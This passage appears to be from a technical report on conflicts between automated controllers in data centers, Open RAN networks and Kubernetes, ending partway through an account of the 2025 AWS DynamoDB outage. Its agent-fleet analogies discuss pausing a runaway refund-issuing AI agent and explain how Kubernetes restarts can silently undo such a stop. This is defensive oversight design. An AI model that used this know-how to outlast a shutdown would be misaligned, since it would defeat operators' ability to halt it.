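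### Setting a target instead of a lever

In the coordinated design, only the efficiency controller changes the processor's clock speed. It adjusts the speed to keep the processor busy for a target share of the time, such as 75 percent. If the processor is busy only 10 percent of the time, the controller gradually slows the clock, which raises utilization and saves power. When the server exceeds its power budget, the server manager raises the utilization target in proportion to the excess.

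Suppose a workload needs 600 MHz of processing. With a 75 percent target, the clock settles at 600/0.75 = 800 MHz. If the server manager raises the target to 80 percent, the clock settles at 750 MHz and power falls. The efficiency controller does not reverse this change, because the slower clock meets the new target.

The outer controllers work similarly. The enclosure manager divides the chassis budget among its servers in proportion to the power each used in the last interval, and the group manager does the same one level up. Each server manager follows the smallest of its own budget and those it receives from above.

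Raghavendra and colleagues prove that the inner pair is stable if demand changes slowly, each controller's corrections are small enough, and the server manager acts slowly enough for the efficiency controller to reach each new target. The proof doesn't account for real processors having only a few clock speeds, and it doesn't cover all five controllers together.

Nested targets take time to work, so a server can briefly exceed its power budget. A brief excess is acceptable for heat, which builds up gradually, but nested targets may be too slow to enforce an electrical limit. For that case, Raghavendra and colleagues suggest a separate controller that overrides the clock directly. The clock then deliberately has two controllers, with a rule for which takes precedence in an emergency. Agent oversight needs the same exception, so that a runaway agent can be paused directly, without waiting for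 another controller to reach a new target.

### What coordination changed

Raghavendra and colleagues tested the full design by simulating 180 servers with utilization records from nine companies' sites. They modeled two types of server, the low-power Blade A with five clock speeds and the larger Server B with six. They set the power budgets 10 percent below the maximum for each server, 15 percent below for each chassis and 20 percent below for the whole group. The table compares four of their arrangements with no power management.

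| Arrangement | Blade A: server budget violations | Blade A: performance loss | Blade A: power savings | Server B: server budget violations | Server B: performance loss | Server B: power savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated | 5% | 3% | 64% | 7% | 6% | 57% |
| Uncoordinated | 8% | 12% | 72% | 1% | 19% | 63% |
| Uncoordinated, most restrictive clock setting wins | 0% | 13% | 71% | 0% | 19% | 50% |
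| Coordinated, but consolidation ignores budgets | 23% | 8% | 76% | 18% | 12% | 72% |

On Blade A, coordination reduced both violations and lost performance. (The paper's text puts the uncoordinated violations at 7 percent instead of 8.) But coordination also saved less power, 64 percent instead of 72, so a manager who looked only at the electricity bill would have preferred the uncoordinated version.

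Server B violated fewer server budgets without coordination than with it (1 percent against 7) but lost about three times as much performance. The better version depends on whether the operator cares more about staying within the power budget or completing the work.

The simulated workloads were also fairly light, with most servers between 15 and 50 percent utilization. Raghavendra and colleagues give this as one reason the differences weren't larger. The simulation leaves out queues, so work that exceeds a server's capacity counts as lost and doesn't add to the load in the next interval. A real backlog could keep a slowed server busy long after the original surge.

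Coordination helped more when power budgets were tighter. When the limits fell to 20 percent below the maximum for a server, 25 percent for a chassis and 30 percent for the group, the coordinated version's power savings on Blade A fell from 64 to 46 percent, with server violations at 2 percent. The uncoordinated version still saved 73 percent, but its server violations rose to 28 percent.

### The most restrictive setting wins

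When controllers request different clock speeds, a simple solution is to use the slowest. In the simulations, this rule eliminated budget violations on both machines, but performance fell by 13 percent on Blade A and 19 percent on Server B, compared with 3 and 6 percent under full coordination.

However, the rule caused very little of that loss. The uncoordinated controllers were already losing 12 percent on Blade A and 19 percent on Server B, so the rule added one percentage point on Blade A and nothing measurable on Server B. It also reduced the savings on Server B's electricity bill from 63 to 50 percent.

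The rule resolves the conflict over clock speed but doesn't otherwise coordinate the controllers, which probably explains why performance didn't recover. The consolidation controller can still move work onto servers that the other controllers have slowed. In an agent fleet, applying the strictest controller's setting could similarly enforce a limit without repairing the damage that the controllers' interactions have done to service.

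The coordinated design also uses a most-restrictive rule, but applies it to budgets. A server manager that receives two budgets follows the smaller one, and the efficiency controller then finds a clock speed that suits the workload. The performance losses are therefore not a reason to reject every most-restrictive rule.

### A separate lever that still causes trouble

The consolidation controller acts through mechanisms that no other controller uses, so its authority is already disjoint from theirs. It can still start a harmful cycle, because a server with a slowed clock completes less work and can appear to have spare capacity.

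For example, Blade A's slowest clock speed is 533 MHz, about 53 percent of its full speed. Suppose its workloads need 80 percent of full-speed capacity, but a power limit keeps it at the slowest speed, so it completes only 53 percent. A controller that treats completed work as demand would calculate that 47 percent of capacity is free. It might then add a workload that needs 40 percent, raising total demand to 120 percent when the server can deliver only 53 percent.

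The sign rule also detects this cycle, because the product of the signs is positive. A slower clock lowers measured work (+), lower measured work attracts more workloads (−), more workloads raise power (+), and higher power slows the clock (−).

The last row of the results table shows the effect of this problem almost in isolation. The nested targets remain in place, so only the efficiency controller changes the clock, but the consolidation controller no longer accounts for the power budgets. On Blade A, server violations rose from 5 to 23 percent and performance loss from 3 to 8 percent. Chassis-level violations rose from zero to 5 percent on Blade A and 15 percent on Server B. Each controller still adjusted the same settings as before, so these increases came from the consolidation controller's missing budget information.

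Turning this controller off would eliminate most of the power savings. Without consolidation, savings fell from 64 percent to 23 percent on Blade A and from 57 percent to 4 percent on Server B.

Raghavendra and colleagues instead give the controller three kinds of information. The first is utilization adjusted for clock speed, which distinguishes a server running slowly at 100 percent from one running at full speed. Without this adjustment, Blade A's savings fell to 56 percent. The second is the power budgets, which limit how much work the controller can place on each server. The third is reports of violations, which make the controller consolidate less aggressively. Without these reports, server violations on Server B rose from 7 to 13 percent.

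They acknowledge that one central controller would solve these problems but consider it impractical because the existing controllers come from different vendors and have access to different information. Companies that buy their agents' cost, infrastructure and safety tools from different suppliers may face the same constraint.

### Coordination with less shared information

With nested targets, each outer controller needs information about which target to change and in which direction. Kansal and colleagues propose a method that works without this information. Each application publishes one number for its quality of service, and other programs don't need information about what the number means or whether higher is better. A controller must acquire a shared lock before changing a setting, so only one controller can make a change at a time.

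A power controller that holds the lock lowers its setting by one step and checks the published numbers. If any of them changes, it reverses the step; otherwise it keeps the lower setting and can try again. Applications reduce their own quality only when their users ask them to save power or the system signals that it still needs to use less power. In the web-server example, the controller would reverse the first slowdown that affected the published quality, before the cycle could begin.

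Kansal and colleagues tested this on a server shared by a video service and a flight-search service. Over 20 runs, the method performed worse than an optimizer that knew the value of each service, but avoided the collapses in quality that blind power limits can cause. The workload must stay fairly steady while the controllers take turns, and the process takes longer as more controllers join. The method also protects only what the applications publish, so a cost cut that leaves an agent's success rate unchanged would pass the check even if it led to more improper refunds.

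Another option is to require consent before a change. *Autonomic management of multiple non-functional concerns in behavioural skeletons* (Aldinucci, Danelutto and Kilpatrick, 2009) proposes separate managers for concerns such as performance, security and power. Each manager labels its possible actions as independent or interfering and must consult the others before taking an interfering one.

Suppose the performance manager is about to start a program on another machine. The power manager ranks the available machines by power consumption, and the security manager identifies those that can be reached through a trusted network. If the only suitable machine is outside that network, the security manager can require encryption, provided the performance manager has a plan prepared for it. Otherwise, the performance manager must abandon the change. Each manager keeps its own expertise, but the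 method depends on someone correctly labeling the interfering actions in advance. *Autonomic management* outlines the method through a use case and leaves its implementation on distributed systems to future work.

No such preparation will catch every harmful interaction. AdaptGuard, a program by Heo and Abdelzaher, monitors a running system for signs of approaching instability and doesn't need a model of the system in advance. It identifies the runaway loop, disconnects it and substitutes conservative settings that don't respond to measurements. It anticipated instability when Heo and Abdelzaher deliberately introduced software faults. Choosing which loop to disconnect would be harder in the web-server cycle, because both policies work as designed and disconnecting either would break the cycle. Disconnecting the speed policy would raise the operator's electricity bill, and disconnecting admission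 control would leave the server unprotected in a real surge.

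## Competing control applications in Open RAN mobile networks

Mobile operators face a harder version of the data-center problem because they can install control applications, or apps, from many vendors without knowing how each app makes its decisions. A radio access network (RAN) consists of the antennas and base stations that connect phones to the rest of the network. Operators traditionally bought a station's equipment and control software from one supplier. Open RAN, which the O-RAN Alliance specifies, splits the equipment into parts with standard interfaces and adds a platform for apps. One app may save energy, another may raise download speeds, and a third may manage handovers, which move a phone's connection from one cell to the next. Some apps act on timescales of 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and others act more slowly.

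*Conflict Management in Autonomous Radio Access Networks* (Wadud, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 106 papers, traces conflicts between such programs back to 4G networks. In those networks, a single vendor wrote all the automated functions and could list every interaction between them. Open RAN operators can't do this, because competing vendors supply apps whose inner workings are hidden, and many of the apps learned their behavior through training. Some platforms are already built to run hundreds of apps.

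### What one owner per parameter removes

The O-RAN Alliance classifies conflicts between these apps as direct, indirect or implicit. A typical direct conflict concerns the cell offset, a setting that influences when phones near a cell's edge switch to a neighboring cell. A load-balancing app lowers the offset to move phones out of a crowded cell, while a handover app raises it to stop phones from leaving too early. The later command replaces the earlier one, and the platform doesn't notify the app whose command it discarded. That app measures no improvement and sends its command again in the next cycle.

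Letting only the handover app set the offset ends this conflict. But another app can still tilt the antenna, which shifts the same boundary between cells. Engineers can anticipate this indirect conflict because they know both settings affect handovers.

In an implicit conflict, they have no such warning. For example, an energy-saving app turns off one of a cell's frequency carriers, and the cell becomes congested. An app responsible for service quality then measures falling speeds but has no information about the cause. Giving each parameter a single owner would not prevent this conflict or the one over antenna tilt.

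In *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN*, Sinha, Dzaferagic and colleagues (2026) tested separate ownership on a working 5G cell with five phones. One app capped the capacity of each of three slices, which are portions of the network reserved for different services. Another app guaranteed capacity to individual phones. In 17 minutes, a detector logged 147 episodes in which a phone's guarantee exceeded its slice's cap, 49 in which the guarantees added up to more than the whole cell's capacity, and 11 in which a cap changed repeatedly.

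These counts don't indicate how common such conflicts are in practice. Every guarantee was 40 percent of the cell, and the rules never let a cap rise above 39 percent, so the conflict was certain. The experiment does show that two apps that control different settings can issue commands that no base station could satisfy together.

Allowing only one controller to set each parameter can also be stricter than necessary. Wadud and colleagues' survey describes simulations of controllers that act only when a measurement leaves an acceptable range. Two such controllers can share a parameter if some of its values keep both controllers' measurements within range.

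### An energy-saving app against a handover app

Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2024), in *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case*, simulated four base stations and 100 moving phones. Two apps could both set the transmit power, measured in dBm, a scale on which every 10 units multiply the power by ten. The conflict develops as follows:

1. A station transmits at the default of 30 dBm, or 1 watt.
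2. The energy-saving app cuts the power to 3 dBm, about 2 milliwatts.
3. Distant phones receive a weaker signal, so some lose their connections or switch cells.
4. The handover app, which is supposed to prevent lost connections, raises the power to 50 dBm, or 100 watts.
5. The station now uses far more energy, which gives the energy-saving app a reason to cut the power again.

Consecutive commands therefore differ by a factor of about 50,000. Giving the energy-saving app sole control of transmit power would prevent step 4 but not step 3. The handover app would still have to deal with the lost connections, but through other settings, so the conflict would become indirect rather than direct. One such setting is hysteresis, which is how much stronger a neighboring cell's signal must be before a phone switches. Lowering it lets phones leave a fading cell sooner but can also make them bounce between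 two cells.

Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz also propose a detector that runs when an important measurement misses its target. It looks up which parameter changed at that moment and which app changed it, then classifies the conflict. It took about half a millisecond and made no errors, but the test used five artificial apps with relationships specified in advance. *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN* (2026) describes a method that also looks for a conflict only after a missed target. By then, customers may already have worse service, which is why other researchers try to predict conflicts before deployment.

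### PACIFISTA's sandbox profiles

The best-known attempt is *PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025), first released in 2024. It runs each app in a sandbox, a test network isolated from customers, and records the settings the app chooses and the resulting performance. It stores these records in a separate profile for each combination of conditions such as traffic, phone movement and signal quality.

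When an operator wants to deploy several apps, PACIFISTA first checks them for conflicts, using the same kind of graph as Sharma and colleagues. It flags any parameter that more than one app controls and any measurement that more than one app's parameters affect.

It then estimates severity by comparing profiles. Suppose *F*₁(*x*) is the share of the time that the first app allocates at most *x* units of capacity to a slice, and *F*₂(*x*) is the same share for the second app. One measure is the largest gap between the two curves:

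*D* = max |*F*₁(*x*) − *F*₂(*x*)|

This measure detects differences well but reflects their size poorly, because it reaches 1 as soon as the two apps' choices stop overlapping. In the tests, app 1 scored 0.98 against app 3 and 1.00 against app 5, although app 5's allocations were much further from app 1's. PACIFISTA therefore bases severity on the area between the curves, which gave 0.49 and 0.81 for the same pairs. It compares performance measurements such as throughput in this way and averages the results into one severity score between 0 and 1.

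The operator sets the highest conflict score it will tolerate and ranks the apps by priority. PACIFISTA deploys the apps that have no conflicts, then adds the rest in order of priority, but only if an app's score against every app already chosen is within the limit. App 1's scores against apps 2 to 5 were 0.21, 0.35, 0.33 and 0.59. With a limit of 0.25, only app 2 could run beside app 1, while a limit of 0.5 excluded only app 5.

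Brach del Prever and colleagues tested this on Colosseum, a testbed that connects radio hardware through emulated signal conditions, in this case those of central Rome. Throughput for the high-bandwidth slice was 16 percent lower with the similar app 2 and 32 percent lower with app 5 than with app 1. But app 2 gave the low-latency slice 51 percent more capacity and reduced its queue of waiting data by 84 percent. Whether two apps conflict harmfully can therefore depend on which customers the operator wants to serve.

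The apps behind these losses each drew their allocations at random around a fixed average every quarter of a second, and none was a learned controller. Brach del Prever and colleagues also profiled three apps trained by reinforcement learning, which had the same goals but controlled different combinations of settings. Their conflict scores were mostly low, but the comparison used separate profiles, so it does not show how the trained apps would respond to one another.

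That matters most for controllers with separate levers. In the earlier two-lever example, profiling each controller separately would not reveal the runaway. PACIFISTA can test a group of apps together as if they were one app, but the number of possible groups rises quickly with the number of apps.

### Predicting joint behavior from separate tests

In 2026, some of the same researchers tried to predict joint performance without testing every group. Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, start from the fact that a shared parameter holds whatever value an app wrote last. An app that writes more often therefore controls the parameter for more of the time. If app *i* acts every τᵢ seconds, its weight is

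*w*ᵢ = (1/τᵢ) / Σⱼ (1/τⱼ)

and the predicted curve is the weighted average of the separate curves. If an energy-saving app acts every 2 seconds and a throughput app every 10, their weights are 5/6 and 1/6.

On Colosseum, with three phones, the throughput predictions were good, with the largest gap between the predicted and measured curves falling between 0.08 and 0.17. The predictions for the shared setting were worse. The gap reached 0.45 when the energy-saving app acted more often, meaning that at some capacity level the predicted share of time was off by 45 percentage points. The energy-saving app changed the allocation in small steps and kept enough capacity to meet demand, so the network rarely reached the low allocations the app had chosen when running alone.

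The method assumes that each app makes decisions in much the same way when the two run together, and Brach del Prever and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may fall when the apps react strongly to each other. It also requires both apps to set the same parameter. Disjoint authority prevents this, leaving no last writer to calculate, so the method covers the kind of conflict that disjoint authority already removes.

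### Profiles outside the tested conditions

PACIFISTA stores a profile for each traffic condition because two apps might be compatible in light traffic and conflict in heavy traffic. These profiles don't show what happens in other conditions. In *Open RAN Conflict Agents*, Kwon and Zhang compared a throughput app with a delay-reducing app in two simulated environments. The apps chose similar allocations in one environment and very different ones in the other. When Kwon and Zhang left one environment out of the data used to predict throughput, the predictions for that environment were poor.

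The proposed ORCA method uses a language model to estimate how strongly each parameter affects performance in a new environment. The model starts from measurements in a known environment, retrieves technical specifications and infers how each effect should change. In 32 unseen simulated environments, ORCA's average error was 0.105, compared with 0.300 for a language model without this structure and 0.589 for simple extrapolation.

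In one test, the throughput app requested more transmit power and more capacity. PACIFISTA allowed both in an unfamiliar environment, although the extra capacity would have come from the delay-sensitive slice. A second method, based on predictions from past data, rejected both. ORCA allowed the power increase but rejected the capacity increase. ORCA takes about 33 seconds to analyze a new environment, after which each decision takes less than a millisecond.

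These results come from a simple simulator with two base stations, and Kwon and Zhang ran the competing methods themselves. The finding that profiles transfer poorly is still credible because it follows from their dependence on conditions, which PACIFISTA's own designers emphasize. A harder test would be needed to show that a language model can reliably compensate for this on a live network.

### How the remedies compare

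In the transmit-power simulation, Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz compared priorities with a negotiated setting. The negotiated setting uses game theory to find a power level that brings both apps as close as possible to their required performance. The table also includes results for blocking and joint training, so its rows don't all come from the same test.

| Remedy | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
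| Block one app | A PACIFISTA limit of 0.25 excludes the app linked to a 32% throughput loss, along with whatever that app would have contributed | Testbed with emulated radio conditions |
| Give energy saving priority | About as many lost connections as with no remedy | Simulation |
| Give handovers priority | Far fewer lost connections, but poor energy efficiency | Simulation |
| Negotiate the setting | 90–100% better energy efficiency than either priority rule; 17% fewer lost connections than with no remedy | Simulation |
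| Train the apps together | Better performance than separate training for a power app and a capacity app | Simulation |

The negotiated setting used less energy per bit than giving the energy-saving app priority, because at 3 dBm the station uses little power but also delivers little data. The priority rules had to choose between two extreme requests, which makes a compromise look especially good. The paper doesn't explain why resetting the power to 30 dBm caused more lost connections than leaving it at the much weaker 3 dBm, so the ranking of the remedies would deserve more confidence if someone reproduced it.

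Tests on physical equipment give some support to ranking apps by priority. Rahman, Duque and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict Mitigation of xApps and Interoperability of O-RAN Components*, report that ranking an energy app and a throughput app kept a distributed testbed stable while high-priority services met their targets. *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* found improved performance in tests with commercial phones, but its framework handles only direct conflicts, in which two apps request different values for the same parameter. A priority rule is easy to apply to these conflicts, but when the apps use separate parameters, someone must first work out which command is causing the harm.

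Negotiation requires predicting well how every measurement will respond to a new setting. Joint training avoids the need for these predictions by letting the apps adapt to each other, but competing vendors would have to cooperate. A related approach merges separately trained apps into one model, which the operator must retrain whenever it adds an app. Wadud and colleagues' survey also found that one proposal for coordinating several learned apps was tested with only one app. A single jointly trained controller is therefore promising, but the case for it is narrow.

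### Checking learned controllers before joint deployment

Learned controllers need to be tested together before deployment, including under conditions chosen to cause problems. ZODIAC, a method described in Wadud and colleagues' survey, searches for network conditions likely to make two apps conflict. This uses limited testing time better than repeating ordinary traffic, although it can only find conditions that its model can generate.

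The quality of the test network matters too. In *COMIX*, Giannopoulos, Spantideas and colleagues (2025) test commands from two learned power-control apps on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network, before sending them to the real one. They suggest that the twin can be the environment in which the apps were trained. This is convenient, but the test would then miss any interaction that the training environment lacks. They also note that implicit conflicts usually become apparent only during long-term operation.

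Approval therefore needs to depend on the conditions tested. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) proposes recording the assumptions behind each decision and reviewing the decision when one of them stops holding. The proposal is a design without experimental results, but ORCA includes a simple trigger of this kind, which compares current network conditions with those on record and starts a new analysis when they differ too much. An agent operator could similarly test its cost, health and behavior controllers together on ordinary and sale-day traffic, and repeat the test whenever a vendor changes the underlying model.

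## Kubernetes: one owner for each setting

Mobile operators may learn that two apps write to the same setting only after installing them. Kubernetes can record who set each value and warn the next writer before the value changes.

Kubernetes runs programs in containers, which package a program with the files it needs. One or more containers form a pod, the smallest unit that Kubernetes starts or stops. Users declare the state they want, such as three copies of a web server, in an object called a deployment. Controllers then make the actual state match it. The deployment controller creates missing pods, the scheduler picks a machine for each one, and a program on every machine keeps the containers there running. All of them read and write the declared and actual state through a central service, the API server. *Kivi* (Liu, Lim and colleagues, 2023) points out that the controllers share this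 state but have no common goal for the whole cluster.

### Recording an owner for each field

The ownership record comes from a feature called server-side apply. A writer, which can be a person or a program, sends its name and only the fields it will manage. The API server records that name as the owner of each of those fields.

Suppose a team has applied a file that declares three copies of a web server, and a release script then tries to apply five. The API server rejects the request because the team owns that field. According to Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply*, the script has three options:

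| What the script does next | Copies | Owner of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the request with "force" turned on | 5 | Script |
| Leaves the number out of its request | 3 | Team |
| Changes its own number to 3 | 3 | Team and script |

If the script forces the change, the team finds out the next time it applies its file, because its 3 now conflicts with the script's 5. If the team and the script share the field, neither can change it without causing a conflict. Shared ownership is looser than disjoint authority, but the owners must agree on the value.

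The record warns writers about conflicts but does not prevent them from changing a setting. Any writer with permission to edit the deployment can force a change or send an ordinary update, which never fails because of ownership and makes the sender the new owner. A writer also does not have to read the object before applying a change, so a forced request based on old information can replace a newer value. This is a danger wherever several programs update the same data, such as a DNS entry (which translates a website's name into an address).

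Kubernetes' developers strongly recommend that controllers always force their changes to objects they own and manage, because a program may have no way to resolve a conflict. This is sensible if each object has only one controller, but if two controllers claim the same field, it brings back the direct conflict that single ownership is meant to prevent.

Strimzi (2026), a project that manages the messaging system Kafka on Kubernetes, uses a more careful version. Its controller first applies a change without force. If there is a conflict, it logs the error, repeats the request with force and logs that too. The controller's value still takes effect, but the log shows that someone else had set a different one. An agent operator should probably copy this, and should also block other writers' access to the most sensitive settings, such as the refund ceiling.

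### Handing the number of copies to an autoscaler

Ownership sometimes has to move, such as when the team wants the horizontal autoscaler, a controller that adds and removes copies as load changes, to take over the number of copies. If the team deletes the number from its file before the autoscaler has written to the field, the number resets to the default of one, because the team was the field's only owner. The web server then drops from three copies to one, possibly under heavy traffic.

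Liu and colleagues describe a real case of this, in which users applied an updated file that didn't specify the number of copies and ended up with too few.

The simplest safe method is to leave the number in the file until the autoscaler changes it. The team's next apply then produces a conflict, which shows that the autoscaler owns the field, and the team can delete its number. A team that doesn't want to wait can use a temporary owner:

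1. Apply a second file that contains only the number 3, under a name such as "handover-to-hpa". The team and the temporary owner now share the field.
2. Delete the number from the main file. The temporary owner keeps it at 3.
3. Wait for the autoscaler to set a new number. It becomes the owner, and Kubernetes deletes the temporary one.

Agent levers need the same care. If the retailer moves the refund ceiling from one controller to another, it should know what value the ceiling takes when no controller owns it. A default of "no limit" could be much worse than a default of zero, which would annoy customers.

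### Two autoscalers on one metric

The number of copies now has one owner, but another controller can still disturb the measurement the autoscaler uses. The horizontal autoscaler tracks utilization, which is the processor time a pod uses as a share of the amount it has requested. Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* gives the rule, which rounds up to a whole number:

new copies = ⌈current copies × current utilization / target utilization⌉

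In an example from Kubernetes (2025), 50 copies run at 90 percent with a target of 75 percent, so the autoscaler increases the number of copies to 60.

A vertical autoscaler changes the size of each pod instead. Kubernetes' *Vertical Pod Autoscaling* explains that it adjusts the pod's resource request based on past and current use. The autoscaler's *Known limitations* page advises against running it alongside the horizontal autoscaler on the same CPU or memory metric.

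A made-up example shows why. Suppose a web server needs 1,200 millicores in total (a millicore is a thousandth of a processor core) and traffic stays constant. The horizontal autoscaler has a target of 50 percent utilization and can run up to 10 copies. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the vertical autoscaler sets each pod's request equal to its usage.

| Step | Copies | Use per copy | Request per copy | Utilization |
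|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 400 | 800 | 50% |
| Vertical autoscaler cuts the request | 3 | 400 | 400 | 100% |
| Horizontal autoscaler doubles the copies | 6 | 200 | 400 | 50% |
| Vertical autoscaler cuts the request | 6 | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| Horizontal autoscaler calculates 12, stops at 10 | 10 | 120 | 200 | 60% |
| Vertical autoscaler cuts the request | 10 | 120 | 120 | 100% |

The web server ends up with the maximum number of copies, each much smaller than before, although traffic never changed. The horizontal autoscaler's target is now 20 copies, but it can't add any more, so it can't respond to a real surge.

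Each autoscaler changes a different setting, so server-side apply reports no conflict, but both control the ratio of use to request and have different targets for it. The horizontal autoscaler's target is for pods to use half of what they request, while the vertical one's is for them to use all of it. The real vertical autoscaler leaves some headroom, which slows the rise in the number of copies, but the targets agree only if it requests exactly twice what each pod uses. With more headroom than that, the number of copies would fall.

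The sign rule from data centers would also have revealed this cycle, because the product of the cycle's four signs is positive. More copies lower the use per copy (−), lower use lowers the request (+), a lower request raises utilization (−), and higher utilization adds copies (+).

Using different metrics breaks the cycle. If the vertical autoscaler changes only memory requests, it no longer affects processor utilization. Google Cloud offers a beta version of a combined autoscaler that works this way. The horizontal autoscaler can also use a measurement that doesn't depend on resource requests, such as the number of customers waiting.

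The guidance for Gardener, a system for running Kubernetes clusters, is less strict. It recommends changing the number of copies for short-term fluctuations and their size for long-term trends, and allows both adjustments to use the same metric, with care. Separating the two by speed should prevent rapid swings, but it can't reconcile incompatible targets. In the example, a slower vertical autoscaler would still lead to the same 10 small copies, only later. To check first, a team can run the vertical autoscaler in a mode that calculates recommendations without applying them.

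### Why Kubernetes can undo a stop

Suppose the retailer runs its customer-service agents on Kubernetes, and the behavior controller kills one that is paying improper refunds. If it kills only the program inside the container, the Kubernetes software on the same machine normally restarts the container. If it deletes the whole pod, the deployment is still set to the same number of copies, so the deployment controller creates a replacement.

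Kubernetes is supposed to work this way. The vertical autoscaler depends on it. In one of its modes, it removes a pod so that the deployment controller will create a new one with a different resource request. The deployment controller replaces a missing pod in the same way whether it crashed or was stopped deliberately. The replacement agent has the same instructions and tools as the old one, and if the agents take their work from a shared queue, it may resume the same refund.

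To make a stop last, the retailer has to change the declared state as well. A safe order would be:

1. Revoke the agent's access to the refund tool, and make sure a replacement can't obtain new access. This limits the damage even if Kubernetes restarts the agent.
2. Suspend anything that could raise the number of copies again, including the autoscaler and any release tool that reapplies the deployment file.
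3. Set the declared number of copies to zero. The deployment controller then removes the pods itself.
4. Check that the pods are gone and the number stays at zero. Then look for refunds that the agent submitted before it stopped.

Deployments also have a "paused" setting, but it only holds back new versions and leaves existing pods running. Setting the number of copies to zero stops every agent in the deployment. To stop agents individually, the retailer can give each one its own deployment.

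The behavior controller also has no authority to change the number of copies, because the health controller owns that setting. The retailer could require the health controller to carry out steps 2 and 3 whenever the behavior controller's pause switch is on, but the stop would then depend on a working health controller. Revoking access to the refund tool doesn't depend on the health controller, which is another reason to do it first.

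### Checking controllers for harmful interactions

An ownership record can't show these interactions, so researchers have looked for them in other ways. Liu and colleagues collected 16 failures that involved complicated interactions, mostly between controllers or between a controller and an event such as a machine going down. In one case, ten pods ran on five machines. The scheduler treated spreading them evenly as a preference, but another controller, the descheduler, treated it as a strict rule, which these machines could not satisfy. So the descheduler removed pods, the deployment controller created replacements, and the scheduler placed the replacements where the descheduler would remove them again.

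In another case, pods used a lot of processor time while starting up, so the horizontal autoscaler kept adding pods, which also had to start up, until it reached its maximum. The original report involved more than 150 pods.

Liu and colleagues built Kivi to find such problems before deployment. It contains simplified models of six Kubernetes controllers and uses a model checker, a program that tries every order in which controllers can act and events can occur. If some order breaks a rule, such as a minimum number of pods, Kivi shows the steps that broke it. It starts with a small cluster and gradually adds machines and pods.

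Liu and colleagues tested Kivi on eight of the failures. It found the fault in every bad configuration and raised no false alarms on corrected versions. None of the failures needed more than three machines and six pods to appear, and most checks took less than 100 seconds. This is encouraging for testing interactions with little time or compute. But they used the same eight cases to decide how large a cluster Kivi should try, so the test is weak evidence about failures that appear only at a larger scale. The six controllers also don't include the vertical autoscaler, so Kivi could not have found the cycle in the table.

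Other researchers test the controllers' actual code. *Automatic Reliability Testing For Cluster Management Controllers* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced Sieve, which injects faults while a controller runs. *Who Watches the Watchers?* (Gu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduced OAT, which tests operators, controllers that each manage a particular application, such as a database. OAT issues management commands and injects faults to check whether the operator damages the application. The table gives the status, at publication, of the faults each paper reported.

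| Study | What it checked | New faults found | Confirmed by developers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Models of six controllers | 2 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Sun and colleagues | Ten controllers | 46 | 35 | 22 |
| Gu and colleagues | Six operators | 86 | 53 | 28 |

Gu and colleagues also analyzed 412 past failures of 13 operators. Of these, 215 came from an operator's interactions with something outside itself, but only 9 of those involved another controller. The researchers say the number is low because one operator usually has exclusive charge of an application. This is some of the best evidence that single ownership works in practice, although failures reported to an operator's developers may underrepresent conflicts elsewhere in a cluster.

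Sole owners still made many mistakes. In 91 of the 215 failures, the operator mishandled the application it was managing, often because it lacked information. One operator lost data by promoting an out-of-date backup copy of a database. Another compared the number 1000 with the text "1000", treated them as different settings, and restarted Kafka every two minutes to correct the difference. An agent's behavior controller could make similar mistakes if it alone set the refund ceiling but had too little information about the refund process.

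A stronger approach is to prove that a controller eventually brings the cluster to its declared state and keeps it there. *Anvil* presents a framework for such proofs and applies it to three controllers. A proof of this kind rules out many failures, but it also implies that the controller will undo any stop that leaves the declared state unchanged.

*Garen* (2026) examined 51 bugs in which Kubernetes controllers acted on inconsistent information. Many remained unresolved, and developers often rejected proposed fixes because the changes would slow the system down or break compatibility with older software. Operators may therefore need to monitor for faults they already know about. *Monitoring and Verification of Multitenant Kubernetes Clusters using TLA+ Trace Checking* (2026) proposes comparing the behavior of a running cluster with a formal specification, partly to catch interference between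 teams that share it. Checking a running system this way may suit agent fleets better than checking a formal model in advance, because nobody can write a short, exact model of a controller that relies on a language model.

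## Two cloud outages of 2025

In October 2025, an outdated value replaced a newer one in a DNS record at Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider. The record held the Northern Virginia region's addresses for DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. For almost three hours, customers in that region had trouble opening new connections to DynamoDB. Later that morning, an AWS health checker took working capacity out of service.

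Giving every setting a single owner, as Kubernetes does, is relevant to the first failure, in which three programs had authority over one record. It would not have prevented the second, in which the health checker stayed within its authority but acted on misleading measurements. A Google Cloud outage four months earlier raises the further question of whether requests should go through when the program that checks them has crashed.

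### Why three programs could write the same record

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a two-part system for managing DNS records. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, and regularly writes a plan for each endpoint, a name that customers connect to. The plan lists the load balancers and how much traffic each should get. Three DNS Enactors carry out the plan by changing records in Route 53, AWS's DNS service. They run independently, each in a different Availability Zone, a separate part of the region.

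Craig Howard, a DynamoDB engineer, explained this design in a talk transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025* (Kazuya, 2025). AWS might need to use the Enactors to recover from a major outage, so they depend on as little as possible and don't communicate with one another. All three do the same work from the same plans, and it normally doesn't matter which one finishes first.

A lock keeps two Enactors from updating the same endpoint at once. The lock is a text record in Route 53 that names its holder and gives an expiry time. Each update starts by deleting and recreating the lock record that the Enactor expects to find. Route 53 applies all the changes in a batch or none, so if another Enactor holds the lock, the update fails and the Enactor tries again later. Other AWS teams keep such locks in DynamoDB, but the system that helps DynamoDB recover can't depend on it.

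An Enactor applies a plan by building a complete new set of records and then pointing the endpoint to it. Engineers can undo a bad plan by pointing the endpoint back to the old set. Old sets accumulate, so a clean-up process deletes plans much older than the one the Enactor just applied.

### How the record became empty

With made-up plan numbers, the failure went like this:

1. Enactor A checks that plan 100 is newer than the last plan applied, then starts updating endpoints.
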